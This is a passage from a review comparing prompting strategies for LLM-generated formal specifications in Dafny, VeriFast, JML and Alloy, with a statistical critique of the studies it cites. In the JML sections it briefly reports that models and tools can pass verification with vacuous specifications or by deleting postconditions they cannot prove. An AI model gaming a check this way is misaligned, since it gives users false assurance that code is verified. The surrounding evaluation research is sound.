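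Eleven problems is a very small sample, and each figure is the best result across five temperature settings. Some of the data are also hard to reconcile. Qwen 3.6-35B solved at most 2 of the 11 problems with the bare prompt, yet the error counts list 438 of its 470 runs with that prompt as verified. I would conclude little more than that the effect of a heading depends on the model and the problem.

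*ATLAS* (2025) presents a system that generates Dafny training data. Training on this data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the original 178 problems, using the signature prompt, from 15.8% to 65.8%, above GPT-4's 53.4%. But only 10% of GPT-4's methods passed human review under that prompt, so GPT-4's raw score is a poor basis for comparison.

Verifier feedback has had a clearer effect. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* compares two ways of using five attempts on 110 programs, 85 of them adapted from the dataset of Misu and colleagues. The model receives working code and has to add the annotations. In direct prompting, it makes five independent attempts. In repair prompting, it makes one attempt and then up to four corrections, each time seeing the verifier's errors (figures are percentages of programs solved):

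| Model | Direct | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 43.6 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-4 gained little from the feedback, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 38 points. The repair prompt also includes advice on common fixes, so not all of the gain comes from the error messages.

Both prompts again combine instructions with examples. The direct prompt has more than 30 rules, such as giving loop invariants a structure similar to the postconditions. It also has short code patterns, including a small method for absolute values that shows where the clauses go. The researchers never tested the rules without the patterns. Even with both, models sometimes put invariants in the wrong place, and software had to move them afterwards.

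Syntax errors are a much smaller problem than they were, appearing in about 27% of GPT-4's outputs but only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Most of the remaining difficulty is in proof helpers, meaning assertions and lemmas. In a statistical model of the results, each additional helper in the human solution reduced the odds of success by about 44%, while each additional line of annotation reduced them by about 5%. Developers usually add helpers only after a proof fails, so it is hard to specify them in advance in a fixed list of steps.

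### DafnyBench and written proof advice

Loughridge and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *DafnyBench*, from 782 existing programs. They removed the invariants and assertions, kept the code and its specification, and had models restore what the verifier needed. Their best model and prompt solved 68%. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that the best newer model solved about 89% with the original prompts. Overall, 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model.

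Scores still depend heavily on retries. In *AxDafny*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5% in a single attempt and 92.7% with repeated repair, while GPT-5.5 rose from 54.6% to 88.9%. These results don't show whether a model can follow the expert's whole procedure, because DafnyBench supplies the heading, conditions and body and tests only the last part.

Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, come closer to testing written expertise on its own. They wrote eight general proof strategies, with no solved problems attached, and made them available to the model after failed attempts. One strategy deals with loops over arrays. In Dafny, `a[..i]` means the first `i` elements and `a[..]` means all of them. When a loop ends with `i` equal to `a.Length`, a fact about `a[..i]` is obviously a fact about the whole array, but the verifier may not make the connection. The strategy is to spell it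 out after the loop:

```dafny
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86% of DafnyBench with the full system, and Banerjee and colleagues attribute about 10 percentage points of that to the strategies. So written advice can help without worked examples. But these strategies are more like the decisions experts tend to leave out of their instructions than a sequence of steps, and the researchers didn't compare the written strategies with solved programs that use the same tricks.

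Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) test a prescribed order of steps without worked examples in *SkillForge*. In their system, GPT-5.5 writes the heading, preconditions and postconditions in one call, then writes the body in another, with instructions not to weaken the specification. If verification fails, software sorts the error into one of four types and chooses a matching repair prompt. The system verified 91.6% of 178 problems (a different set from the one used by Misu and colleagues). Without the separate specification step, it verified 80.3%, or 20 fewer problems.

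That is the most direct support so far for writing the specification first, but it is weak because removing the step also removes a call to the model, a syntax check and some advice on preconditions. The paper's figures also conflict. It analyses 36 problems that a rival system failed and SkillForge solved, but the rival's score implies only 32 failures in total. Many of the paper's references are about unrelated subjects such as advertising and 5G networks.

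Liu and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting with ordinary repair, which scored 77.5% against 73.6% for repair alone, a difference of seven problems. Their plain one-shot prompt and the first attempt of the repair-only method also differ by seven problems, although both should be the same request to the same model. The gain from chain of thought is therefore no larger than the variation between two runs of one prompt. None of these later studies compares steps alone, examples alone and the two together, so they don't test the prompts missing from the GPT-4 experiment.

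## Evidence from VeriFast: expert steps given as instructions

Fan and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that listed an expert's steps but included no solved examples. They used VeriFast, a verifier that needs more annotation than Dafny. The steps made almost no difference overall, with GPT-4o making 539 errors with the basic prompt and 555 with the steps. In a later, larger study, the same group chose retrieved examples over the steps, but the evidence for that choice is weak.

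### Permissions, predicates and a counter

VeriFast, developed at KU Leuven in Belgium, verifies C, Java and Rust programs. Like Dafny, it needs preconditions and postconditions (together called a contract) and loop invariants. Programmers write these in special comments that the compiler ignores. The comments must also specify which memory each part of the program may use. In C, two pointers can refer to the same memory, so a program can free it through one pointer and then read it through the other. VeriFast rules out such errors with separation logic, in which a statement about a memory location also serves as permission to use it.

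Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that adds one to a counter. Here it is with the names changed and a simple predicate filled in:

```c
struct counter { int n; };

/*@ predicate Count(struct counter *k, int x) = k->n |-> x; @*/

void add_one(struct counter *k)
  //@ requires Count(k, ?x) &*& x < INT_MAX;
  //@ ensures Count(k, x + 1);
{
  //@ open Count(k, x);
  int old = k->n;
  k->n = old + 1;
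  //@ close Count(k, x + 1);
}
```

The expression `k->n |-> x` means that the field `n` of the counter `k` holds the value `x`, and that the code may read and change that field. VeriFast's term for such a permission is "heap chunk". The predicate `Count(k, x)` is a named wrapper around this chunk.

In the precondition, `?x` names the counter's initial value so that the postcondition can refer to it. The symbol `&*&` means "and", but also requires any memory described on its two sides to be separate. If `a->n |-> 1 &*& b->n |-> 1` holds, `a` and `b` must be different counters. The condition `x < INT_MAX` rules out the overflow that would occur when adding one to the largest possible integer.

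VeriFast goes through the function line by line and keeps a list of the chunks it has:

1. At the start, the list contains `Count(k, x)`.
2. The `open` statement replaces this with its definition, `k->n |-> x`.
3. The next two lines read and change the field, which VeriFast accepts because the field's chunk is on the list. The chunk is now `k->n |-> x + 1`.
4. The `close` statement wraps this up again as `Count(k, x + 1)`.
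5. At the end, VeriFast removes the chunk that the postcondition promises to the caller and checks that nothing is left over, since a leftover chunk would mean that the program had lost track of some memory.

Without the `open` statement, verification fails at the line that reads `k->n`, because the list contains only `Count(k, x)`. The permission is inside that predicate, but VeriFast doesn't unwrap predicates automatically, as Jacobs (2025) explains in *Verifying purely unsafe Rust programs with VeriFast* using a similar function that deposits money into an account. Without the `close` statement, the line that changes the field passes, but the postcondition fails. *VeriFast's separation logic* (2025), a formal account of the tool, describes the two commands as generally required, though VeriFast has a feature that can add them in simple cases.

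Wrapping the fields in a predicate hides the memory layout from callers. If a developer adds a field to the counter, the predicate has to change, but the contracts that use it can stay the same. In the bank example from Jacobs, one predicate covers the balance, the overdraft limit and a record that the program allocated the memory. A predicate can also refer to itself, which is the only way to describe a linked list of any length in VeriFast.

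Permissions also help at each call. Suppose a caller has two counters, `k` at 5 and `m` at 9, and calls `add_one(k)`. The caller hands over the chunk for `k` and gets it back with the value 6. It keeps the chunk for `m` throughout, so VeriFast can conclude that `m` is still 9 without checking the body of `add_one`.

The hard part for a language model is knowing where to put the `open` and `close` statements. That depends on which chunks are on the list at each line, and the list doesn't appear in the file. An instruction to "insert the necessary `open` and `close` statements" therefore relies heavily on the model being able to carry out each step.

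### 539 errors against 555

Fan and colleagues compared two prompts on GPT-4o. The basic prompt asks, in a few sentences, for verifiable specifications. The other gives step-by-step instructions based on "the logical progression followed by experts". It contains no solved problems, so it is a procedural prompt in the strict sense.

The researchers took 21 C programs that people had already verified with VeriFast, including stacks, linked lists and a file-copying program. They removed annotations to make three versions of each. For the counter, the versions differ like this:

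| Input | What the model receives | What it still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| English description | The code and a comment saying that it adds one | The whole contract, `open` and `close` |
| Partial contract | The contract without `x < INT_MAX` | The missing bound, `open` and `close` |
| Full contract | The contract with `x < INT_MAX` | `open` and `close` |

A model given the partial contract has to identify that the precondition is too weak and strengthen it. If it leaves the contract unchanged, it can't succeed, because VeriFast will find the possible overflow.

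GPT-4o produced 126 files from 21 programs, using three inputs and two prompts for each, and only 9 of the files verified. The paper doesn't report how many of the nine came from each prompt, so the comparison between prompts relies on error counts. When a file failed, the researchers fixed it by hand until it verified and recorded each error they had to fix. This is slow, but it prevents a syntax error at the top of a file from hiding the proof errors below it.

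In the table below, the first number in each cell is the count for the basic prompt and the second is the count for the steps:

| Type of error | English description | Partial contract | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification in the wrong place | 54 → 72 | 1 → 8 | 0 → 0 |
| Other compilation errors | 49 → 51 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 19 |
| `open`, `close`, `assert` or `leak` | 49 → 57 | 65 → 65 | 77 → 47 |
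| Other verification errors | 80 → 86 | 77 → 71 | 55 → 59 |
| Total | 232 → 266 | 161 → 164 | 146 → 125 |

The output averaged 8.6 errors per file with the basic prompt and 8.8 with the expert steps. Compilation errors rose from 136 to 170, while verification errors fell from 403 to 385.

Many of the errors concerned facts that a model can't learn from being told what order to work in, for example to write the precondition before the loop invariant. The researchers traced 114 errors to implicit limits on number types such as `size_t`, and another 27 to the preconditions of library functions such as `fread`.

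GPT-4o kept the intended behavior of the contracts in 106 of the 126 files and of the C code in 123. When it weakened a contract, it usually left out a property, such as an account's balance after a transaction.

### Being told where a contract goes, and being shown

The steps explicitly told GPT-4o where to put preconditions and postconditions. On the English descriptions, it still misplaced more specifications with the steps (72) than without them (54), which surprised the researchers.

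VeriFast contracts go between a function's heading and its body, as in Dafny. The English description was a comment above the function, and GPT-4o may have translated it in place. It could also have learned to put contracts above the function from other tools, such as Frama-C, another verifier for C, which puts them there.

GPT-4o almost never misplaced specifications when the input already contained a contract. Even with the basic prompt, it misplaced only one on the partial contracts and none on the full ones. So it did much better when the input showed the right position than when the prompt stated a rule about it. This fits the idea that format is easier to show than to describe. It isn't quite evidence for worked examples, though, because the model only had to leave the existing contract in place. Copying the layout from a different function would have been harder.

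On the partial contracts, misplaced specifications rose from one with the basic prompt to eight with the steps. Perhaps the instructions to write a contract led GPT-4o to write one that the file already had. If so, a sentence allowing it to skip completed steps might have helped.

These counts are less reliable than they look because this kind of error tends to repeat within a file. If GPT-4o puts contracts above the heading throughout a program with six functions, that counts as six errors. The 18 extra errors could therefore come from three or four of the 21 files, and the paper doesn't give counts per file.

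### The exception with full contracts

The one large improvement was in errors involving `open`, `close`, `assert` and `leak`, which fell from 77 to 47 when GPT-4o received full contracts. Fan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step instructions work well for these auxiliary annotations once the preconditions and postconditions, and the predicates they depend on, are in place.

This makes sense because the annotations depend on each other. Under the contract for `add_one`, the function receives `Count(k, x)` and must return `Count(k, x + 1)`, which determines what the model should open and close. If the model has to invent the contract and gets it wrong, careful work on the later steps may only produce annotations that match the mistake. It would therefore be better to settle the contract first, preferably with a person checking it, and use the steps for the rest.

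There are two reasons to doubt this result, though. It is the largest drop among 30 comparisons (ten types of error for each of three inputs), and some large differences will appear by chance among that many. The remaining errors on the same inputs also rose from 69 to 78, which cancels almost a third of the gain.

The results for the basic prompt are also strange. Its errors with `open`, `close` and similar statements rose from 49 to 65 to 77 as the inputs improved, although a better contract should make those statements easier to write. GPT-4o may have added less to files with complete contracts because they resembled finished ones. If so, the steps may have helped mainly by mentioning that `open` and `close` statements were still missing. Adding a sentence that says this to the basic prompt would test the explanation, and it would be a much simpler fix than a full expert procedure.

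### The comparison with few-shot prompting

Fan and colleagues contrast their steps with the few-shot prompt that Misu and colleagues used for Dafny. They say their own prompt breaks down specification writing into more descriptive and actionable steps. The VeriFast paper has no few-shot condition, so it does not test instructions against examples. The researchers left that for future work.

The Dafny prompt is also a poor representative of few-shot prompting, because its examples were divided into steps. The main difference between the two prompts is where the steps appear, which is in the instructions for VeriFast and inside solved problems for Dafny. Comparing their scores wouldn't show the effect of this difference, because the studies also used different models, languages and tasks. GPT-4 wrote short Dafny methods from scratch, while GPT-4o annotated existing C programs that manipulate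 memory.

The two studies are therefore compatible with several explanations. The solved problems may have produced most of the gain in Dafny. Or perhaps the steps produced it, but VeriFast was too hard for GPT-4o with any prompt. Only 9 of 126 files verified, so there was very little success for a better prompt to improve on.

### Eight prompts in the follow-up study

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied the question again in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, using ten models and 303 functions from 60 C programs. One function, which adds a node to the end of a linked list, has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of auxiliary annotations, including a lemma to prove that two adjoining pieces of a list form one longer piece.

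Their procedural prompt has three steps:

1. Write the preconditions and postconditions of each function, covering its behavior, memory safety and limits on integers, and put them between the heading and the body.
2. Write loop invariants where there are loops, making sure that they hold on every pass and imply what must be true after the loop.
3. Add the statements that the proof still needs, such as `open`, `close` and uses of lemmas.

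The researchers compared this with a basic prompt and two retrieval prompts, which add passages from the VeriFast tutorial and verified programs to the basic prompt. One retrieval prompt finds this material by matching words and the other by comparing embeddings. Each of the four prompts came in two forms, one that gave the model a whole program and one that gave it a single function at a time.

The study again had no ordinary few-shot prompt, because the researchers considered that retrieval already provided similar examples. That is reasonable when looking for the best prompt, but the retrieved tutorial passages also explain how VeriFast works, so any gain could come from the explanations. In the two-by-two grid of steps and examples, the study covers the plain request and the steps alone, with retrieval as a rough substitute for examples alone. It doesn't test the steps and retrieval together.

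The first pilot used GPT-4o, full contracts and 45 functions that the researchers had written, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. Word-matching retrieval with one function at a time verified 64% of the functions, while the other seven methods each verified at most 56%. It also had the fewest errors, at 63. The paper reports only that the others had more than 67, so at least one was probably close behind.

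The paper doesn't give a separate score for the procedural prompt. Its results show only that neither form of the prompt scored above 56%, so the prompt could have ranked second or last.

### How much 45 functions can show

The percentages correspond to 29 functions for the winner and 25 for the runner-up, a difference of 4 functions or 8.9 percentage points. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

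$$\sqrt{\frac{0.644 \times 0.356 + 0.556 \times 0.444}{45}} \approx 0.103$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +29 points (1.96 standard errors either way), so the data are compatible with retrieval being much better than the runner-up or somewhat worse.

The samples weren't independent, however, because every prompt was tested on the same 45 functions. A paired test makes use of this by counting only the functions that were verified with one prompt but not the other. If the prompts were equally good, each of these functions would be equally likely to have been verified with either one.

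The paper doesn't report the results for each function, but the winner must have won four more of these tosses than it lost. Here are three ways that could have happened:

| Only the winner verified | Only the runner-up verified | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 28.9% |
| 12 | 8 | 50.3% |

Pairing the results by function does not make the difference statistically significant. Even in the best case, where the procedural prompt verified nothing that retrieval missed, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 12.5%, well above the usual threshold of 5%. A lead of six functions with no losses would lower it to 3.1%. The pilot could therefore have shown that retrieval beat the procedural prompt only if the procedural prompt had verified at most 23 functions, or 51%.

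Two further problems make the lead less convincing. The researchers picked the best of eight methods, and the best score in a group tends to include some luck. The 45 functions come from only ten programs. Functions in the same program often share predicates, so one misunderstood predicate can spoil several results.

Fan and colleagues recognised that a pilot on one model might be biased, and later ran all eight prompts on ten models. Word-matching retrieval again did best, with a median of 16 verified functions whether the model received one function at a time or the whole program. The other six prompts had medians of at most 14.5. This is better evidence than the pilot, but the lead over the next best prompt is only 1.5 functions out of 45. Both experiments also used the same functions, so any quirks in that set would affect both results.

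The six lower-scoring methods include retrieval by embeddings, which also gave the models tutorial text and verified programs. So giving the models examples wasn't enough to match the winning method, and the choice of examples may have mattered as much as having them. The choice of model mattered more than either. Across the eight prompts, the three best models had medians of 20.5 to 23 verified functions, while the other seven had medians of at most 15.

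The researchers could have afforded a larger test. With independent samples, a difference of 8.9 points would need about 230 functions per prompt for the interval to just exclude zero, and the full dataset has 303. The study mainly took up the researchers' time, because they inspected the outputs by hand, but the verifier gives its verdicts automatically. GPT-4o cost $171 for 909 functions in the full study. At that rate, running the missing combination of steps and retrieval on the 45 pilot functions would have cost around $9.

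### What still went wrong with retrieved examples

The full study used only the winning retrieval prompt, so its results don't show whether the steps help or hurt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o annotated all 303 functions, once for each of the three kinds of input. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 results (31.4%). The rate was 24.6% with English descriptions, 29.5% with partial contracts and 39.9% with full contracts.

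GPT-4o verified only 36.3% of the functions with full contracts, compared with 64% in the pilot, although the prompt was the same. The pilot programs were easier, averaging 32 lines of specifications, while the 50 programs from VeriFast's repository averaged 91. The prompt that works best on short programs may not be the best for longer ones.

Success also depended heavily on the type of function. Functions with simple memory use verified 51.2% of the time, but those with loops only 11.4%. All three models are now old, so current ones may do considerably better.

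The success rates for English descriptions may be slightly too high. The researchers counted a function as successful if VeriFast accepted it, and judged separately whether the contract still had its intended meaning. Of the 909 contracts written from English descriptions, 114 were weaker than they should have been. The researchers don't report how many of those 114 verified.

To find out why functions failed, the researchers hand-corrected 354 failed attempts at 50 functions with low success rates and found 1,652 errors. They classified 23% as compilation errors and 71% as practical errors, in which the annotations were logically sound but didn't give VeriFast enough to complete the proof. The other 6% were theoretical errors, in which the logic was wrong or too weak. For example, one loop invariant specified that an array had ten elements when the proof needed all ten to be zero.

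The abstract's figure of 94% for errors in verifier-specific knowledge combines the compilation and practical errors, which probably overstates how much of the problem is missing facts. The practical errors include 270 involving lemmas, and working out which lemma a proof needs can take reasoning. The 50 functions were chosen for their difficulty, so the percentages may not apply to failures in general.

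Still, the error counts show where an expert's procedure would have to be more detailed. In 858 cases, VeriFast needed a heap chunk that wasn't available at that point. The researchers could fix 767 errors by changing `open`, `close`, `assert` or `leak` statements, of which 58% were missing and 31% were redundant. The third step of the procedural prompt tells the model to add such statements, but as described in the paper it doesn't explain how to decide where they go. A more useful version might be this (an illustration, not a tested prompt):

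```text
Keep a list of heap chunks, starting with those in the precondition.
- Before a line that uses a field, find the field's chunk. If it is
  inside a predicate, add an `open` statement for that predicate.
- After each line, update the list.
- Before each return, compare the list with the postcondition. Add a
  `close` statement for each predicate that still has to be rebuilt.
```

For `add_one`, this would produce exactly the two statements the proof needs. It also makes the model write down the list of chunks, which otherwise exists only inside VeriFast. The model might still make mistakes with recursive predicates and lemmas, where it has to choose between several ways to open or combine the chunks.

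Human experts don't have to do all this bookkeeping themselves, because VeriFast's editor displays the current chunks at every step, as Jacobs shows. Checking that display is therefore part of how an expert works. Fan and colleagues suggest giving models the same information when a proof fails. They also found that VeriFast's own feature for adding `open` and `close` statements could fix 39.4% of the errors involving those statements, with no change to the prompt.

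## Evidence from Java, TLA+ and Alloy specifications

In Java, adding an expert's questions to a prompt that already contained examples helped a little. A much larger effect reported for TLA+ probably comes from a fault in the test set-up. The Alloy study varied the examples and had no expert steps. None of these studies tested expert steps without examples.

### Expert questions on top of Java examples

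The Java Modeling Language (JML) lets programmers write preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants in special comments in Java code. A verifier called OpenJML then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. A JML contract for the smallest-element method could look like this:

```java
//@ requires a != null && a.length > 0;
//@ ensures (\forall int j; 0 <= j && j < a.length; \result <= a[j]);
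//@ ensures (\exists int j; 0 <= j && j < a.length; \result == a[j]);
public static int findSmallest(int[] a)
```

`\result` stands for the returned value. The precondition also has to exclude `null`, because a Java array variable may not point to any array.

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, introduced FormalBench, a set of 700 small Java programs. The model receives working code and has to add a specification that OpenJML can prove. The researchers compared four prompts:

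- The plain request casts the model as a JML expert and asks for preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and assertions.
- The few-shot prompt adds two worked examples and some rules about how JML comments begin and end.
- The chain-of-thought prompt is the few-shot prompt plus "Let's think step by step!"
- The least-to-most prompt is the few-shot prompt plus three questions.

In least-to-most prompting, as introduced in 2022, the model splits a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in order, using each answer in the next step. Le-Cong and colleagues did the splitting themselves. They prompt the model for the weakest preconditions, then the strongest postconditions, and then anything needed to prove those postconditions, such as loop invariants. The weakest precondition excludes only inputs that the code can't handle, and the strongest postcondition describes the result as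 precisely as possible. These steps are the same for every program and follow nearly the same order as the VeriFast steps, so this is a combined prompt in the two-by-two grid.

The researchers tried all four prompts on five models. Their measure of consistency is the share of programs whose specification OpenJML proved (in percent; the averages are simple means):

| Model | Plain request | Examples | Examples, "step by step" | Examples, expert questions |
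|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.6 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 2.7 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.4 |
| Average | 8.1 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 13.6 |

Completeness measures how much a specification says. Software plants small faults in the program, for example by reversing the comparison in `findSmallest`, and counts how many of the faulty versions no longer verify. A specification without postconditions would let nearly all of them through. These are the completeness scores, also in percent:

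| Model | Plain request | Examples | Examples, "step by step" | Examples, expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 83.3 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.2 | 82.6 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| Average | 84.3 | 81.2 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

The examples and syntax rules together raised the average success rate by 4.3 points. Much of that gain probably came from correcting syntax. About 25% of the responses to the plain request were invalid, compared with 5% for the few-shot prompt. The plain request often failed because the model wrote ordinary documentation comments. Stating the rule that JML comments begin with `//@` might have fixed many of those responses without any examples.

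The expert questions added another 1.2 points, while "Let's think step by step" changed almost nothing. Both prompts contain the same examples, so comparing them gives an unusually good estimate of how much more an expert's questions help than a generic request to reason. The difference is 1.4 points in success and 3.8 in completeness.

The gain from the questions is too small to trust for any single model. GPT-4o gained 1.6 points over the few-shot prompt, or 11 programs, and the standard error is about 1.9 points if the runs are independent. But all five models improved on both measures. If the models' results were independent, all five would improve on a given measure by chance about 3% of the time. The results aren't fully independent, because the models were tested on the same programs.

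The gain in completeness may come mostly from the second question's request for the strongest postconditions, rather than from the order of work. Asking for the strongest postconditions is almost the same as asking for a high completeness score. Adding "make the postconditions as strong as possible" to the few-shot prompt would test this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

Completeness scores also cover only the specifications that verified, so each prompt is scored on a different set of programs. CodeLlama-34B reached 100% completeness with the plain request, but its success rate was 0.1%, or one program out of 700. When the other models received examples, their completeness may have fallen simply because they verified harder programs. The expert questions raised both scores, which is more convincing.

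The questions mainly helped with programs that run straight through or branch. On programs with loops, the success rate stayed below 10%, even though the third question explicitly asks for loop invariants. Models also often used JML's `\sum` and `\product`, which OpenJML can't reason about. An expert would define a helper function instead, but none of the three questions mentions this. When Le-Cong and colleagues sent errors back to the three best models with advice and examples for each type of error, the success rate rose from about 16% to 20%.

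Models were also sensitive to edits that don't change what a program does, such as renaming variables or swapping the sides of comparisons. They failed on 27% to 39% of the edited versions of programs they had previously annotated successfully. Some of these failures are sampling noise, since the models ran with a fairly high randomness setting, but a prompt effect of one or two points is still small by comparison.

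### The empty cell in the grid

In *VeriAct*, Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026) reran the FormalBench prompts on six models. They used five prompts in all, including one with "step by step" and no examples. These still don't cover every combination of prompt style and examples, because a generic sentence like "step by step" counts as a plain request.

For GPT-4o, the paper gives exact rates for three of the prompts. The first figure in each cell is the number verified out of 118 tasks from SpecGenBench, an older Java benchmark, and the second is out of 511 FormalBench tasks:

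| | No worked examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No expert steps** | 47; 91 | 55; 98 (with "step by step") |
| **Expert steps** | Not tested | 54; 102 |

Replacing the generic sentence with the expert questions lowered the score by one task on SpecGenBench and raised it by four on FormalBench. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Using the examples with the generic sentence raised the score by eight tasks on SpecGenBench and seven on FormalBench.

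Misu and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that reads the verifier's error messages and rewrites the prompt to avoid those errors. Starting from the plain request, it raised the SpecGenBench result from 47 tasks to 55, matching the best hand-written prompt, but gained only four tasks on FormalBench. It found no better version of the prompt with expert questions. These results hint that better instructions can do as much as two examples, at least on the easier benchmark. The test doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, though, because the optimiser could also add code patterns to the prompt.

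### Specifications that verify but say little

Verification rates can hide vacuous specifications. Across all the methods they compared, Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those had no JML at all. AutoSpec, a system that combines prompts with program analysis, verified 38.5% of FormalBench with one model and no examples. In all 255 successful cases, the output was the original Java program with nothing added.

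Other specifications have a postcondition that leaves most of the behavior open. One method in the study swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. OpenJML accepted a model's specification that required only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter. That postcondition would let `b` become `Q`, and it doesn't restrict the output for capitals. The precondition also excluded digits, which the method handles correctly.

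The researchers built Spec-Harness to find such gaps automatically. It replaces the method's body with a fixed input and output, such as the array 3, 1, 2 and the result 1, and uses OpenJML to try to prove that the postcondition accepts the pair. It then substitutes a wrong result and tries to prove that the postcondition rejects it. Without the `\exists` line, the contract for `findSmallest` would accept 0 as the result. Similar checks find preconditions that exclude valid inputs or admit inputs on which the method fails.

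Only 35.6% of the verified specifications passed at least three-quarters of both kinds of postcondition check. The most extreme case was Houdini, a tool from 2001 that uses no language model. It fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes. Houdini produced verified specifications for 94.2% of SpecGenBench, compared with 68.3% for the best prompt. But the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which has the same effect as `requires false`.

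On SpecGenBench, 64.4% of the verified specifications from the FormalBench prompts passed the postcondition checks, compared with 41.1% for AutoSpec and 44.0% for SpecGen, a system that repairs specifications using verifier feedback. Only about 2% of those from the FormalBench prompts lacked a postcondition. All the FormalBench prompts, even the plain request, include an explicit instruction to write postconditions. The bare prompt in the GPT-4 study of Dafny had no such instruction, and 46% of the verified methods had no postcondition. The languages and models differ, but the contrast fits the suspicion that adding a one-sentence instruction would have fixed much of the problem in Dafny.

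Feedback about weak postconditions also helps. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents access to Spec-Harness and then scored the results on separate inputs. With OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of that name), the share of tasks with adequate postconditions rose from 60% to 75% on SpecGenBench and from 25% to 41% on 120 FormalBench tasks. With Claude Code, the shares rose from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%. But Claude Code verified fewer specifications (74% instead of 86% on SpecGenBench), because stronger postconditions are harder to prove within a limited number of attempts.

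### Java examples without steps

Ayon and Ahmed (2026), in *AutoReSpec*, tested JML prompts with zero, two and four examples and no expert steps. They ran seven models ten times on each of the 120 programs in SpecGenBench. Each cell gives the number of programs verified at least once, followed by the completeness score:

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62; 89.8% | 74; 91.0% | 76; 89.9% |
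| GPT-4o | 74; 85.6% | 76; 81.8% | 79; 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67; 10.7% | 53; 47.7% | 57; 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41; 36.5% | 62; 79.5% | 61; 82.0% |
| Phi 4 14B | 45; 34.8% | 58; 75.8% | 57; 73.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43; 58.5% | 60; 87.4% | 54; 89.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12; 6.4% | 40; 56.3% | 44; 60.2% |

The first two examples added 11 programs on average, and the next two added less than one. This supports the idea that a few examples are enough if they mostly convey format.

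Examples led Llama 3 8B to write specifications with more content. These were harder to prove, so the model verified 53 programs, compared with 67 without examples. But its completeness without examples was only 10.7%, so most of those specifications must have had very little content. Counting only verified programs would make it look as if examples hurt this model.

For the open models, examples improved the content of the specifications more than their verification rate. Average completeness across all seven models rose from 46% to 74%. The two strongest models already scored above 85% without examples and gained little or nothing.

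Verifier feedback had the opposite effect. With repeated corrections, 85 of Phi 4's programs passed verification, up from 57 with four examples, but completeness fell from 73.0% to 63.2%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. A model can pass verification by deleting a postcondition it can't prove, which Spec-Harness would detect but OpenJML doesn't.

AutoReSpec, the full system, uses the program's structure to choose two models and how many examples to include, and calls the second model only if the first fails. It verified 119 of the 120 programs, with a completeness of 60.3%. It draws its examples at random from a curated set, and Ayon and Ahmed didn't test whether choosing them by similarity would help.

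### Showing GPT-5 an unfamiliar format in Alloy

Alloy is a language for describing the structure of a system as sets and the relations between them. A tool searches for concrete instances that fit the description, up to a size that the user chooses. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write test cases, which people can use to check a specification before they rely on it. For a library, a test case might look like this (an illustration):

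```alloy
sig Book {}
sig Member { borrowed: set Book }

run OneLoan {
  some m: Member, b: Book {
    Member = m
    Book = b
    borrowed = m->b
  }
} for 1 Member, 1 Book expect 1
```

It describes a library with one member, who has borrowed the only book. `expect 1` means the specification should allow this situation. A negative test ends with `expect 0` and describes a situation the specification should rule out.

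GPT-5 received 43 requirements in English, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and had to write three positive and three negative tests for each. The prompt without examples described the format of a test in words. The one-shot prompt added an Alloy model, an explanation of its features and one test case. The few-shot prompt introduced the language gradually, with five test cases along the way. These are the results for the 258 tests:

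| Prompt | Correct syntax | Valid tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 137 | 118 (46%) | $4.20 |
| One example | 226 | 205 (79%) | $3.69 |
| Five examples | 255 | 247 (96%) | $3.56 |

Two repeats of the five-example run gave 251 and 246 valid tests, so results varied far more between prompts than between runs of the same prompt. Most of the gain was in syntax. Cunha and Macedo suspect that GPT-5 had seen few Alloy test cases in training, because most publications about Alloy don't use them.

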